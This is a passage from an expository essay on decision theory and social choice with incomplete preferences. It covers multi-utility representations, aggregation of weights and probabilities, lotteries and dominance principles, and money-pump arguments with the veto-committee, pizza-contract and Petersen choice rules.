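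Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells, and later Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, proved the theorem that people now use. It applies to any transitive ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes that meets the independence and continuity conditions of expected utility theory. Some set of utility functions represents such a ranking, meaning that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The ranking is complete exactly when a single function is enough.

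Different sets of functions can represent the same ranking. Adding a third row to the table, with equal weight on both agents, would not change the ranking, because that row is a mixture of the other two. We therefore shouldn't read the functions as separate opinions that a person holds.

Individuals can also have sets of utility functions, for several reasons mentioned in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2012). Someone may be unable to compare some options, unsure of her tastes, or torn between several "selves". Or she may have a definite utility function that the planner can't identify.

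### Harsanyi's theorem with gaps

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that individuals and society all have complete rankings. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) dropped this assumption for both but kept the other conditions of expected utility theory. They also kept a form of the Pareto principle in which society finds one lottery at least as good as another if every individual does.

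They proved that, given a technical condition, each utility function in society's set must be a weighted sum of one utility function from each person's set, with no negative weights. If every individual has a complete ranking, each person contributes only one function, and the functions in society's set can differ only in their weights, which is Sen's method. Anyone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises except that society's ranking must be complete therefore ends up with a set of admissible weights, which may be as wide as the Pareto principle allows or as narrow as a single point.

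Society's ranking can also leave fewer pairs of options unranked than any individual's does. If Ann and Bob each have two utility functions, adding one of Ann's to one of Bob's can give society a complete ranking, even though neither Ann nor Bob has one.

How much a person counts can depend on which of her utility functions society is using. In one of Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's examples, society has two utility functions of its own. The first gives person 2 a quarter of the weight and uses one of her utility functions, while the second gives her three-quarters and uses another. Society never uses the other two pairings of weight and utility function. This would be hard to justify to person 2, but it doesn't violate the Pareto principle.

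This theorem, like Harsanyi's, covers one fixed set of preferences. In the 2012 paper, the same three economists looked for a rule that would work whatever sets of utility functions people had, and that also satisfied a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Such a rule has to use every utility function in each person's set, unless it ignores that person completely. It can't settle Ann's indecision by picking one of her functions, so if anyone it doesn't ignore has an indeterminate utility function, society must have one too.

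Danan later gave a sharper version of the impossibility. Suppose a rule covers people with incomplete preferences, treats two options as equally good whenever everyone does, and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. If society's ranking is always complete and satisfies the independence condition for lotteries, society must always be indifferent between all options.

The proof starts from the fact that, under these conditions, society's ranking of x and y can depend only on how much better or worse x might be than y for each person. Suppose Ann and Bob both think x is between one and three units better than y. If they were less certain, and thought x might be anything from three units worse to three units better, nothing would distinguish x from y, so a complete ranking would have to treat them as equally good. Danan shows that if x is at least as good as y when people's ranges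 are wide, this must remain true when the ranges are narrower. The same goes for y compared with x. A complete ranking must therefore treat x and y as equally good in the original case too, even though Ann and Bob both prefer x.

Society can avoid this result by giving up completeness, which leads back to a set of weights. Alternatively, it can stop requiring independence for lotteries and score each option by its lowest weighted sum. For k between 1/2 and 2, agent 1 has between one-third and two-thirds of the total weight. The lowest score is then 3.3 for P and R and 4 for Q, so Q wins. If every weight is admissible, this cautious rule becomes the worst-off rule.

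Danan suggests that the group first apply the incomplete ranking, then use the cautious rule only where that ranking has a gap. In the example, the first stage eliminates S and D, and the second selects Q. This gives the group a decision, but the second stage, like the worst-off rule, requires comparing the agents' levels of utility as well as their gains and losses.

### When people decline to judge

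The Pareto principle applies only when everyone can compare the two options. If some people think policy A is better than policy B and the rest can't compare them, the principle doesn't apply, even though nobody thinks B is at least as good as A.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose an axiom called Pareto* for such cases. Under Pareto*, if no individual finds one option at least as good as another, society mustn't either. In the example, society may rank A above B or leave them unranked, but it can't rank B above A or treat them as equally good.

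They proved that this requires society to use every combination of individual utility functions, assuming that everybody's functions rank at least one pair of outcomes in the same order. For any choice of one function from each person's set, society's set must include some weighted sum of the chosen functions. The 2015 theorem, by contrast, restricts which functions society may use.

Suppose Ann and Bob can't decide between a tram and a bus. Each has one utility function that makes the tram three units better and another that makes the bus one unit better. The Pareto principle allows society to add up the two functions that favour the tram, ignore the others, and rank the tram first. Pareto* rules this out because neither Ann nor Bob finds the tram at least as good as the bus. Society's set of utility functions must therefore include one that ranks the bus higher, such as a weighted sum of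 the two functions that favour the bus.

If everyone shares a particular utility function, Pareto* requires society to have it too. If everyone has the same set of functions, the two principles together require society to have that set. This seems right for a planner who is supposed to represent people's preferences.

The drawback is that society can never rank two options when no individual can. If no resident can compare two designs for a bridge, the city has to leave them unranked, even though it has to build one. A defender of Pareto* can reply that the city is free to choose either design, as long as it doesn't present its choice as the better one.

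Pareto* also doesn't prevent people from being given too little weight. It requires some weighted sum for each combination of functions, but the weights can be anything, including zero for all but one person. In the five-option example, each agent has only one utility function, so every range or single value of k satisfies the axiom. The axiom limits what society can do with people's indecision, but it has little bearing on conflicts between people who have made up their minds.

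### Disagreement about inequality

A group may agree about how to compare its members' utilities and still disagree about how much inequality matters. Miyagishima and Yoshida, whose partial ranking came up earlier, have shown what such a ranking looks like if it meets four conditions:

- It is continuous, so that small changes in utility don't cause sudden jumps.
- If an option is better for someone and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
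- It approves of transfers from better-off people to worse-off people (the Pigou–Dalton principle).
- The ranking of two options doesn't depend on people who are equally well off in both.

Miyagishima and Yoshida proved that a set of evaluation functions represents such a ranking. Each function gives every person a score, which rises with their utility but never at an increasing rate, and adds up the scores. Functions whose scores level off faster give more priority to the worst off. Miyagishima and Yoshida interpret the set as the range of views about inequality in a society.

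Suppose we can compare the two agents' utilities directly, and some people want to add the utilities while others want to add their square roots.

| Evaluation function | P | Q | R | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 | 3.46 | 2.83 |

Everyone agrees that P is better than D, but they disagree about whether P is better than Q or S. The same is true of R, which ties with P on both functions because each option gives one agent 10 and the other nothing. When k ranged from 0.7 to 1.4, P and R both ranked above Q, but neither ranked above the other. Two groups can therefore both have incomplete rankings of the same options but need to settle different questions to complete them.

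### Who chooses the range?

One objection is that choosing a range of weights is a value judgement, just like choosing a single weight, except that the group now has to choose two arbitrary numbers instead of one. Moving the lower limit from 0.6 to 0.7 puts P above Q, and it's hard to see what could justify one limit rather than the other.

Choosing a range of weights is still a value judgement, but a weaker one than choosing a single weight. Because the rankings are nested, anyone who favours a single weight inside the range already accepts every comparison that the range supports. Someone who thinks k is 0.8 and someone who thinks it is 1.3 can both agree that P and R are better than Q. They would disagree about how P compares with R, and the range leaves that pair unranked. Similarly, Cato and Fleurbaey look for partial rankings between the Pareto principle and a complete ranking, because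 complete rankings of how to divide goods build in strong value judgements.

The exact limits often don't matter either. To rank P above S, the group only has to agree that k is more than 3/7, so the lower limit could be 0.5 or 0.6. The group can publish the threshold for each comparison so that people can see which comparisons depend on a doubtful judgement.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as moving wealth from the very rich to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. Pivato also answers sceptics who think we can't compare different minds at all. Someone deciding whether to have therapy or go to university has to compare her present self with a future self who may want different things. If she can do that, she can plausibly make some comparisons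 with other people. This argument supports wide ranges of weights better than narrow ones, since she is much more like her future self than like most strangers.

A group of more than two people may be able to get its weights from its own members. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) suppose that some pairs of people have complete joint preferences, which imply a rate of exchange between their utilities. They also assume that if two separate coalitions both prefer x to y, so does the combined coalition. The rates must then be consistent, so if one unit of Ann's utility counts for two of Bob's, and one of Bob's counts for three of Cara's, one of Ann's must count for six of Cara's. In a group of ten people, nine suitably linked pairs are enough to determine all the weights. A group of two can't use this method, because its only pair is the one that disagrees.

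If the comparisons are themselves opinions, the group also has to combine different opinions about the range, which, as Sen notes, looks like another problem of social choice. The cautious method is to admit every weight that any member considers reasonable, but this gives people a reason to exaggerate. Agent 2 could claim that k might be close to zero, and the group could then never rank P above Q, S or D. Agent 1 could do the same to R by claiming that k might be enormous. If both did so, the group would be back at the Pareto ranking, where each agent has a veto. If the group instead admits only the weights that both consider reasonable, they have a different reason to exaggerate, because each would gain by proposing a range that favours her own best option. The two ranges might then not overlap at all.

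## Risk and disagreement about probabilities

In the five-option example, a fair coin flip between P and R gives each agent an expected 5. Q gives each agent only 4, so by the Pareto principle the group prefers the coin flip. Every set of weights gives the same ranking, because if k is agent 1's weight divided by agent 2's, the coin flip scores 5k + 5 and Q scores 4k + 4.

But under the Pareto ranking the group prefers neither P nor R to Q, and the same is true if k can be anything from 1/2 to 2. So the group would give up Q for the lottery, but not for either of its prizes. The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair, since both agents prefer the lottery to Q as long as the chance of P is between 40% and 60%.

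### Can a lottery be better than its prizes?

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposed Negative Dominance, which forbids such preferences. Under this principle, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. (Getting Q for certain counts as a lottery with one outcome.) The principle is hard to deny for anyone with a complete ranking, because violating it would mean preferring a lottery whose best outcome was no better than the other's worst. But if a ranking has gaps, the principle can conflict with the independence condition of expected utility theory.

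Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) explains the proof with a collector called Mira. She always wants more marbles and more matchsticks, values each extra one as much as the last, and neither seeks nor avoids risk. But she can't rank giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, against keeping what she has. The proof has four steps:

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good to Mira as keeping what she has. So is an even chance of winning or losing four marbles.
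2. By independence, a four-sided die that picks one of these four results is also exactly as good as keeping what she has.
3. Now improve two of the results. If Mira loses four matchsticks, she also gets four marbles, and if she loses four marbles, she also gets four matchsticks. She must prefer this improved die roll to what she has.
4. In two of the four results, Mira now gains four marbles and loses either four matchsticks or none. Only the matchsticks vary, so this pair is as good to her as gaining four marbles for two matchsticks. Likewise, the other pair is as good as gaining four matchsticks for two marbles. By independence, the improved die roll is as good as a coin flip between those two trades.

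Mira must therefore prefer the coin flip to what she has, even though she doesn't prefer either trade. Lederman's more general versions of the proof also cover collectors who dislike risk or care less about each extra marble.

In defence of Negative Dominance, Lederman points out that Mira can't decide between keeping what she has and making either trade. It would be strange if she could decide once a coin was going to pick the trade for her.

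Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply with an example. One job offer pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly has a good reason to prefer the fixed offer, because it gives more of both than the coin flip does on average. She may prefer it even if she can't rank it against either outcome of the coin flip.

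This reply is even stronger for a group. Agent 1 prefers P to Q and agent 2 prefers R to Q, so neither violates Negative Dominance by wanting the coin flip. Only the group's ranking violates it, and the agents' preferences explain why.

Lederman showed that a consistent theory can keep Negative Dominance and give up independence, but it has odd results. Under it, Mira would find the matchstick gamble and the marble gamble each exactly as good as what she has, but not a coin flip between the two gambles. Lederman has doubts about giving up either principle, and also considers whether rational preferences have to be complete.

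A group could satisfy both principles by using a wider set of utility functions. One function might assign a score of 1 to an option if both agents get at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Q would then score 1 and the coin flip 0, so the group wouldn't prefer the coin flip. But this would go against the wishes of both agents.

### Opaque sweetening

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, built a puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening, on options that stay unranked after a small improvement to either. Francis and Gustafsson's version involves someone who can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet, even if one of them pays a dollar more. She must choose between two gambles on the same coin:

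| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet plus $1 | Lawyer plus $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives her the same chance of each career with a dollar added, so she must prefer it according to a principle called stochastic dominance. But whichever way the coin lands, she won't prefer the sweetened gamble's result to the plain one's. Some philosophers conclude that she may choose either, since she knows she would have no preference if she saw how the coin landed.

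Francis and Gustafsson answer that what we will think later isn't always a guide to what we should think now. If two bets offer the same prize, one if a fair coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, we know we will prefer one of them once the coin has landed, but we should still be indifferent beforehand.

They also argue that it shouldn't matter which side of the coin goes with which career. Their argument uses an apple, an orange and some poison, with three equally likely states:

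| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble is the one above it with the poison and one fruit swapped. Both fruits are clearly better than poison, so nobody should care which state has the fruit and which has the poison. So G1 is as good as G4. The only difference between those two is that the apple and the orange are swapped, so that swap can't matter either, even for someone who can't rank the fruits. By the same reasoning, we can swap the careers in the sweetened gamble, which then beats the plain one on both heads and tails.

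The argument relies on transitivity and on ignoring states in which two gambles give the same result. Someone could reject the second assumption, but the permissive view has drawbacks too. Lederman notes that the best-developed theory of this kind would let Mira refuse a coin flip that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails. *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses opaque sweetening to argue that no decision theory for such preferences can meet a handful of plausible constraints at once.

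Someone can choose the sweetened gamble and still accept Negative Dominance, because being a lawyer with an extra dollar is better than being a lawyer without it. Mira's coin flip is harder to justify because neither of its prizes is better than what she has.

For a group, the case for sweetening is straightforward. Suppose the plain gamble gives P on heads and R on tails, and the sweetened one gives R on heads and P on tails, plus one extra unit of utility for each agent. Each agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 6, so both prefer the sweetened gamble. They know that once the coin lands, one of them will wish the group had chosen the plain one.

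### Before and after the draw

Before the coin is flipped, both agents prefer a flip between P and R to Q and to the status quo, D. Afterwards, one of them has 10 and the other has nothing, though she would have had 4 under Q or 2 under D. Economists call the points of view before and after the flip ex ante and ex post. If the loser can refuse the result, neither agent can count on an even chance of 10, so their agreement depends on whether they can commit to accepting it.

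Francis and Gustafsson mention that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended the principle that we should decide as we would with full information. If the group uses the worst-off rule, it would prefer Q to both P and R, so it knows in advance that it will regret the coin flip. Under this principle it should choose Q, even though both agents want the coin flip.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume a complete ranking. Under the Pareto ranking, a fully informed group wouldn't favor Q, because it would leave Q unranked against whichever option the coin picked. This weakens the objection to the coin flip, and the agents' agreement beforehand is a good reason to go ahead. But agent 2 has agreed only to a risk of getting nothing, and may still object to the result. The same is true when groups use lotteries as voting procedures.

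### When each side expects to win

Now suppose two agents disagree about the odds. They have quarrelled and can either apologise, which gives each of them 0, or fight a duel, which gives the winner 10 and the loser −30. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 and prefers the duel.

The two agents can't both be right about their chances of winning. Each needs more than a 75% chance for the duel to be worthwhile, and they can't both have that. They agree on the duel only because they disagree about both who will win and who should win. Economists call this spurious unanimity.

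The coin flip between P and R is different because both agents benefit at the same odds. Their interests conflict, but their agreement doesn't depend on either being wrong about the coin.

### Why different beliefs lead to a dictator

Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries with known odds. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, showed that if people judge the odds themselves and everyone has different beliefs, a group that follows expected utility theory and always respects unanimity must have a dictator. The result assumes that people's interests are varied enough, for example that each person cares about some things that don't affect anyone else.

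For example, suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks it is 30%. A ticket gives Ann one unit of utility if it rains. She expects to gain by buying it for less than 0.7 units or selling it for more, and Bob doesn't care whether she does either. If the group respects unanimity, it must approve of both trades, which it can do only if it also thinks the chance of rain is 70%.

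Bob can trade a similar ticket that affects only him, so the group must also think the chance is 30%. The group can avoid this contradiction only by giving one of them no weight, since it then doesn't care what happens to that person's ticket.

This argument doesn't depend on spurious unanimity, because Ann and Bob never bet against each other and each ticket affects only one person. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, confirms that weaker principles lead to the same problem. The group need only respect unanimity about outcomes that are certain and follow each person's judgement on matters that concern only that person.

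### Ranges of probabilities

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) let individuals and the group have a range of plausible probabilities. An individual or group prefers one policy to another only if the first has higher expected utility for every probability in the range. This is like using a range of weights, except that the uncertainty is about facts.

Suppose the French government thinks that, under some climate policy, the chance of four degrees of warming is between 10% and 50%, while the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. Danan and colleagues proved that if the European Commission respects unanimity and gives both governments some weight, it can use only probabilities that both find plausible, here 40% to 50%. If France's range were 10% to 30%, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and the Commission would have to ignore one of the governments.

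An incomplete group ranking is not enough to avoid the impossibility. If Ann and Bob each have an exact probability, the group still needs a dictator. It can't solve the problem by treating every probability from 30% to 70% as plausible. At 30%, Ann's ticket is a bad buy at a price of 0.6, so the group would fail to approve it.

Strangely, the overlap rule also requires the Commission to be more precise the more the governments disagree, until their ranges stop overlapping. If France's range were 10% to 41%, for example, the Commission would have to use a probability between 40% and 41%. A single government with an exact probability could also force it on the Commission.

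Nakamura found that the problem is worse if people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. The group must then ignore someone unless there is at least one probability that everyone considers most plausible. If France's best estimate is 45% and Britain's is 46%, the Commission can't give weight to both, even if each finds the other's estimate nearly as plausible as its own.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura apply their Pareto* principle to beliefs. A reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the probability of each state is between 20% and 80%, so each one's expected utility from the reform is between −50 and 10. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so under Pareto* the group can't either.

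But the reform's total is −40 in both states, so a group that gives Ann and Bob equal weight must prefer the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura proved that under Pareto* a group can give weight to several people only if they all have the same precise probabilities. Sharing a range of probabilities isn't enough, because people can reserve judgement for opposite reasons.

### Which agreements should count?

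Economists have responded by asking groups to respect only some unanimous preferences. We can compare their proposals on five cases. The first is the choice between Q and the coin flip between P and R. The second replaces the coin with a court case that leads to P if agent 1 wins and R if agent 2 wins, and each agent is 90% sure of winning. The third is the duel, and the fourth is Ann's rain ticket at a price of 0.6. The fifth is a joint venture that gives both agents 10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. One agent puts the chance of success at 80%, and the other puts it at 60%.

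| When unanimity counts | Coin flip | Court case | Duel | Rain ticket | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some single probability would justify everyone's preference (no-betting) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities (common-belief) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Everyone's preference would survive adopting anyone else's probabilities (exchange) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
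| Everyone has the same preferences over the possible outcomes (common-taste) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The no-betting condition rules out the duel, but it still requires the group to follow Ann and Bob on their own rain tickets. So if Ann and Bob have different exact probabilities, a group that always respects the condition still needs a dictator.

The last three principles let the group give everyone some weight. Danan and colleagues report that under the common-belief principle, the group's probabilities are a weighted average of the individuals'. They prove that under the common-taste principle, every probability the group uses must be an average of probabilities that individuals find plausible. In the climate example, the Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%. It would also have guidance if the governments' ranges didn't overlap. Kurata and Nakamura show that the exchange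 principle has the same effect.

The drawback is that the group may overrule Ann about a ticket that affects only her. This matters less if the group lets people make such decisions for themselves and ranks only the options that affect several people.

The common-taste principle also leaves the group a lot of freedom. In the earlier example, Ann and Bob both get 30 from a reform in one state and −70 in the other, so the reform is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 70%. Ann thinks the probability is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%. Neither supports the reform, but the group could adopt a probability of exactly 80% and go ahead. A common-taste version of Pareto* prevents this by requiring the group to use, for every pairing of one of Ann's probabilities with one of Bob's, at least one average of the two. This version avoids the impossibility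 because it applies only when Ann and Bob want the same outcomes.

A more cautious method ranks one policy above another only if it does better under every average of people's beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) traces this approach to Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues, who worried that psychological biases had distorted people's beliefs. The method often leaves policies unranked, but it rejects the duel if both agents have equal weight, because the total is −20 whoever wins.

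All these theorems still give the group a complete ranking of outcomes that are certain, with a fixed weight for each person. A group that can't agree on weights can combine a range of weights with a range of probabilities. If k ranges from 1/2 to 2, and agent 1's chance of winning the duel or the court case ranges from 10% to 90%, the duel's weighted total never exceeds −7. The group can therefore reject the duel without settling who is more likely to win or whose utility counts for more. The court case is better than Q for some combinations and worse for others, so the group leaves the two unranked. The coin flip, whose odds nobody disputes, ranks above Q for every weight, even though one agent will end up with nothing.

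## Acting over time without a complete ranking

Most of the examples so far involve a single decision. But groups that share a river or a budget have to keep deciding, and the options they reject now affect which ones they have later. If they can't rank some options against each other, a series of choices that each look reasonable can leave every member worse off.

Whether this happens depends on how the group chooses between unranked options. Sen's maximisation rule, usually called maximality, permits P, Q and R in the five-option example because no option ranks above any of them, but it doesn't help the group pick one. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) distinguishes the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice she actually makes.

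Maximality treats unranked options differently from tied ones. If only P and S are available, the group may choose either. If Q is added, the group may no longer choose S, because both agents prefer Q to S, but it may still choose P. If P and S had been tied, adding Q would have ruled out both.

### Two ways to lose

Suppose the group has Q, and a trader offers P in exchange. The group hasn't ranked P against Q, so it may accept. The trader then offers S for P, and the group may accept that too. If it does, it ends up with S, which is worth one unit less to each agent than the Q it could have kept.

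In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls this a single-souring money pump, because it uses one slightly worse ("soured") version of what the group already had. Money-pump arguments try to show that certain preferences are irrational by describing a situation in which someone with those preferences would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming.

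A single-sweetening money pump uses a slightly better version instead. The group starts with S, and the trader offers P. The trader offers Q only if the group accepts P.

| Money pump | Starting option | First offer | Second offer | How the group loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | Q | P | S | It accepts both offers and ends with S |
| Single-sweetening | S | P | Q | It refuses the first offer and keeps S |

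The stamp collector described earlier, who has circular preferences, wants to make every trade that costs her money, whereas the group here is permitted but not required to make the trades. If it tosses a coin over each offer in the souring case, it has a 50% chance of keeping Q, a 25% chance of ending with P and a 25% chance of ending with S. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anybody, because the trader may end up only swapping P for Q.

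When an agent's ranking doesn't compare two options, the agent can choose between them at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, a paper on the design of AI systems, defines a lack of preference between two options as choosing between them at random. An agent could also keep what it already has unless it prefers what is on offer.

### A committee whose members all have vetoes

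In 2019, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that an agent that keeps what it has can't be exploited. Such an agent behaves like a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. In the souring case, agent 2 vetoes the swap from Q to P, so the committee keeps Q. Every trade the committee makes moves it up the Pareto ranking. This ranking has no cycles, so the committee can never end up with something worse than it had.

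The committee as a whole has no utility function because, as shown earlier, the gaps in the Pareto ranking are not ties. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any ranking of finitely many options that has no cycles. Each member has one utility function, as in a multi-utility representation. The number of members needed depends on the ranking, and the ranking of the five options needs two.

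Wentworth's main example was a financial market, which economists often cite as the model of a system that leaves no easy profits. Its traders accept only deals that make none of them worse off. The market's next move depends on how earlier trades have distributed wealth among the traders, who will never agree to redistribute it. A committee's position likewise depends on its history, since it keeps whichever of P or R it starts with.

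### The pizza contract

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind. With David Lorell, he argued that members of a veto committee would do better if they gave up some of their vetoes. Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza and rank the toppings as follows:

| | Best | | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| David | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |

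John and David will get several chances to swap their current pizza for another, and either can veto any swap. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni and could have reached it by accepting anchovy first.

Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract. John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

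David might still refuse to sign. Suppose they expect 20 evenings when they can swap mushroom for anchovy, and 60 when they can swap anchovy for pepperoni. David would gain on the first 20 evenings but lose on the other 60. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David has only a one-in-three chance of giving up his.

| Average number of evenings with | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
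|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Randomised contract | 0 | 60 | 20 |

Under the randomised contract, they have anchovy as often as before, on average, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on the other 20 evenings. Both prefer this to no contract.

The general argument applies whenever a group prefers B to A but hasn't ranked C against either. The group can agree to accept some swaps from A to C and some from C to B, with the probabilities set so that it gets C as often as before. Overall, this replaces some A with B. If the ranking contains no such trio, every gap in it behaves like a tie, and the group already has a utility function. Holliday and Kelley's condition on unranked options, described earlier, rules out the same trios. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that a group with gaps in its ranking has a reason to keep signing contracts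 until its preferences are complete.

In the five-option example, agent 2 could let the group move from S to P if agent 1 let it move from P to Q. But if they can enforce any contract, both would prefer a coin flip between P and R, worth 5 to each, to Q. Once the coin has landed, the group does exactly what one agent wants. So the argument gives the group a reason to complete its ranking, but that ranking might be a randomly chosen dictator's. The agents would have to bargain over the terms.

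### What the contract depends on

Wentworth and Lorell offered the argument as a sketch and pointed out several weaknesses. One is that John and David have to agree about which offers are likely. If David expects 60 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and John expects only 20, they may not find a probability that suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two might bet on the difference or insure each other, but that takes another contract.

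The contract also has to be enforceable, because John would be better off breaking his promise when they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy. An individual might avoid this problem by changing her own preferences in advance, but two people or two towns need a court or some other way to hold each other to the deal.

Finally, John and David are oddly short-sighted. They consider future offers carefully when they sign the contract, but then judge each swap only by whether they like the new pizza better than the old one. If many vegetarians wanted to trade sausage for mushroom, John and David should accept a mushroom pizza that neither wants to eat, to trade later. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this combination makes sense if a far-sighted designer, or evolution, has shaped a short-sighted agent. John and David could also value each pizza by what they expect to get for it later, but the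 contract would have to allow for those values changing as time ran out or new information came in.

### Looking ahead instead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the short-sighted veto rule is at fault and that the gaps do no harm. An agent can compare whole sequences of trades before it starts. It should reject a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It can then choose freely among the rest.

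This blocks both money pumps. An agent that starts with Q and knows which offers are coming can keep Q or end with P, but it won't end with S. If it starts with S, it accepts P, because keeping S is worse than going on to Q. For the souring case, the agent only needs a simpler policy from Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which is never to settle for anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

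Thornley intended the rule for a single agent, and it is riskier for a group. After the group moves from S to P, the rule permits it to stop there. A single agent that can't rank P against S has no grounds for complaint, but stopping at P would leave agent 2 with nothing, down from 3 units at S. Agent 1 would like to stop at P and can veto the move to Q. Agent 2 should therefore agree to the first move only if agent 1 can be held to the second, which again requires an enforceable contract.

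Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which offers they will get. Thornley answered that they can compare gambles instead. Suppose the group has only a 50% chance of being able to go on to Q if it moves to P. Moving to P and then taking Q if possible is worth 7 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. Staying at S is worth 3 to each, so the group may reasonably stay there. Both agents gain from the plan only if the chance of being able to reach Q is above 75%.

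An agent that has no idea Q might become available isn't irrational for missing it, just as a person isn't irrational for not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. And an agent that doesn't know what it missed has no reason to change its preferences.

One reader wasn't satisfied with the answer about gambles. Moving to P leads either to Q, which ranks above S, or to P, which doesn't rank below it, so isn't it always a mistake to stay at S? Thornley pointed out that this way of comparing gambles goes round in a circle. Take the person in the earlier example who can't rank law against poetry, even after a small change in pay. By the reader's principle:

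1. She must prefer law to a coin flip between slightly worse-paid law and slightly better-paid poetry.
2. She must prefer that coin flip to poetry.
3. She must prefer poetry to a coin flip between slightly worse-paid poetry and slightly better-paid law.
4. She must prefer that second coin flip to law, which is where she started.

### Strong maximality and Petersen's rule

Bradley had already proposed a stricter version of maximality for rankings that have gaps and aren't fully transitive. Imagine a teacher who has only rough marks for three students:

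| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher puts one student ahead of another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is ahead of Bob in maths and level with him in English, so she ranks above him. Carol is ahead of Bob in maths but behind him in English, so the teacher treats those two as equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked.

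If there is one prize, maximality lets the teacher give it to Ann or Carol, because nobody ranks above either. Bradley thinks it is odd to rule out Bob but not Carol, since the teacher regards them as equally good. Strong maximality first eliminates every option that ranks below another, then any option equal to an eliminated one, and so on. This eliminates Bob, then Carol, so the prize goes to Ann.

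Bradley proved that, for finitely many options, this rule always permits at least one option exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is never better than the first. When a ranking is transitive, strong maximality and ordinary maximality permit the same options, so the five-option example is unaffected.

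Sami Petersen extended the rule to sequences of choices in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent keeps the plans that are strongly maximal among those it can still carry out. If several remain, it rejects any that was less choiceworthy at an earlier stage than another remaining plan. Suppose the group has given up Q for P and can now give up P for S. P and S are both maximal among the remaining options, but when Q was available, S was impermissible and P was permissible, so the group keeps P.

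Petersen proved that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, and that any plan it finds acceptable now will stay acceptable as it carries the plan out. This holds if the agent picks the best plan afresh at each step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent instead works backwards from its own future choices, that condition isn't needed.

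### Has the agent just picked a utility function?

Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule chooses a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. On this view, choosing the plan fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at once.

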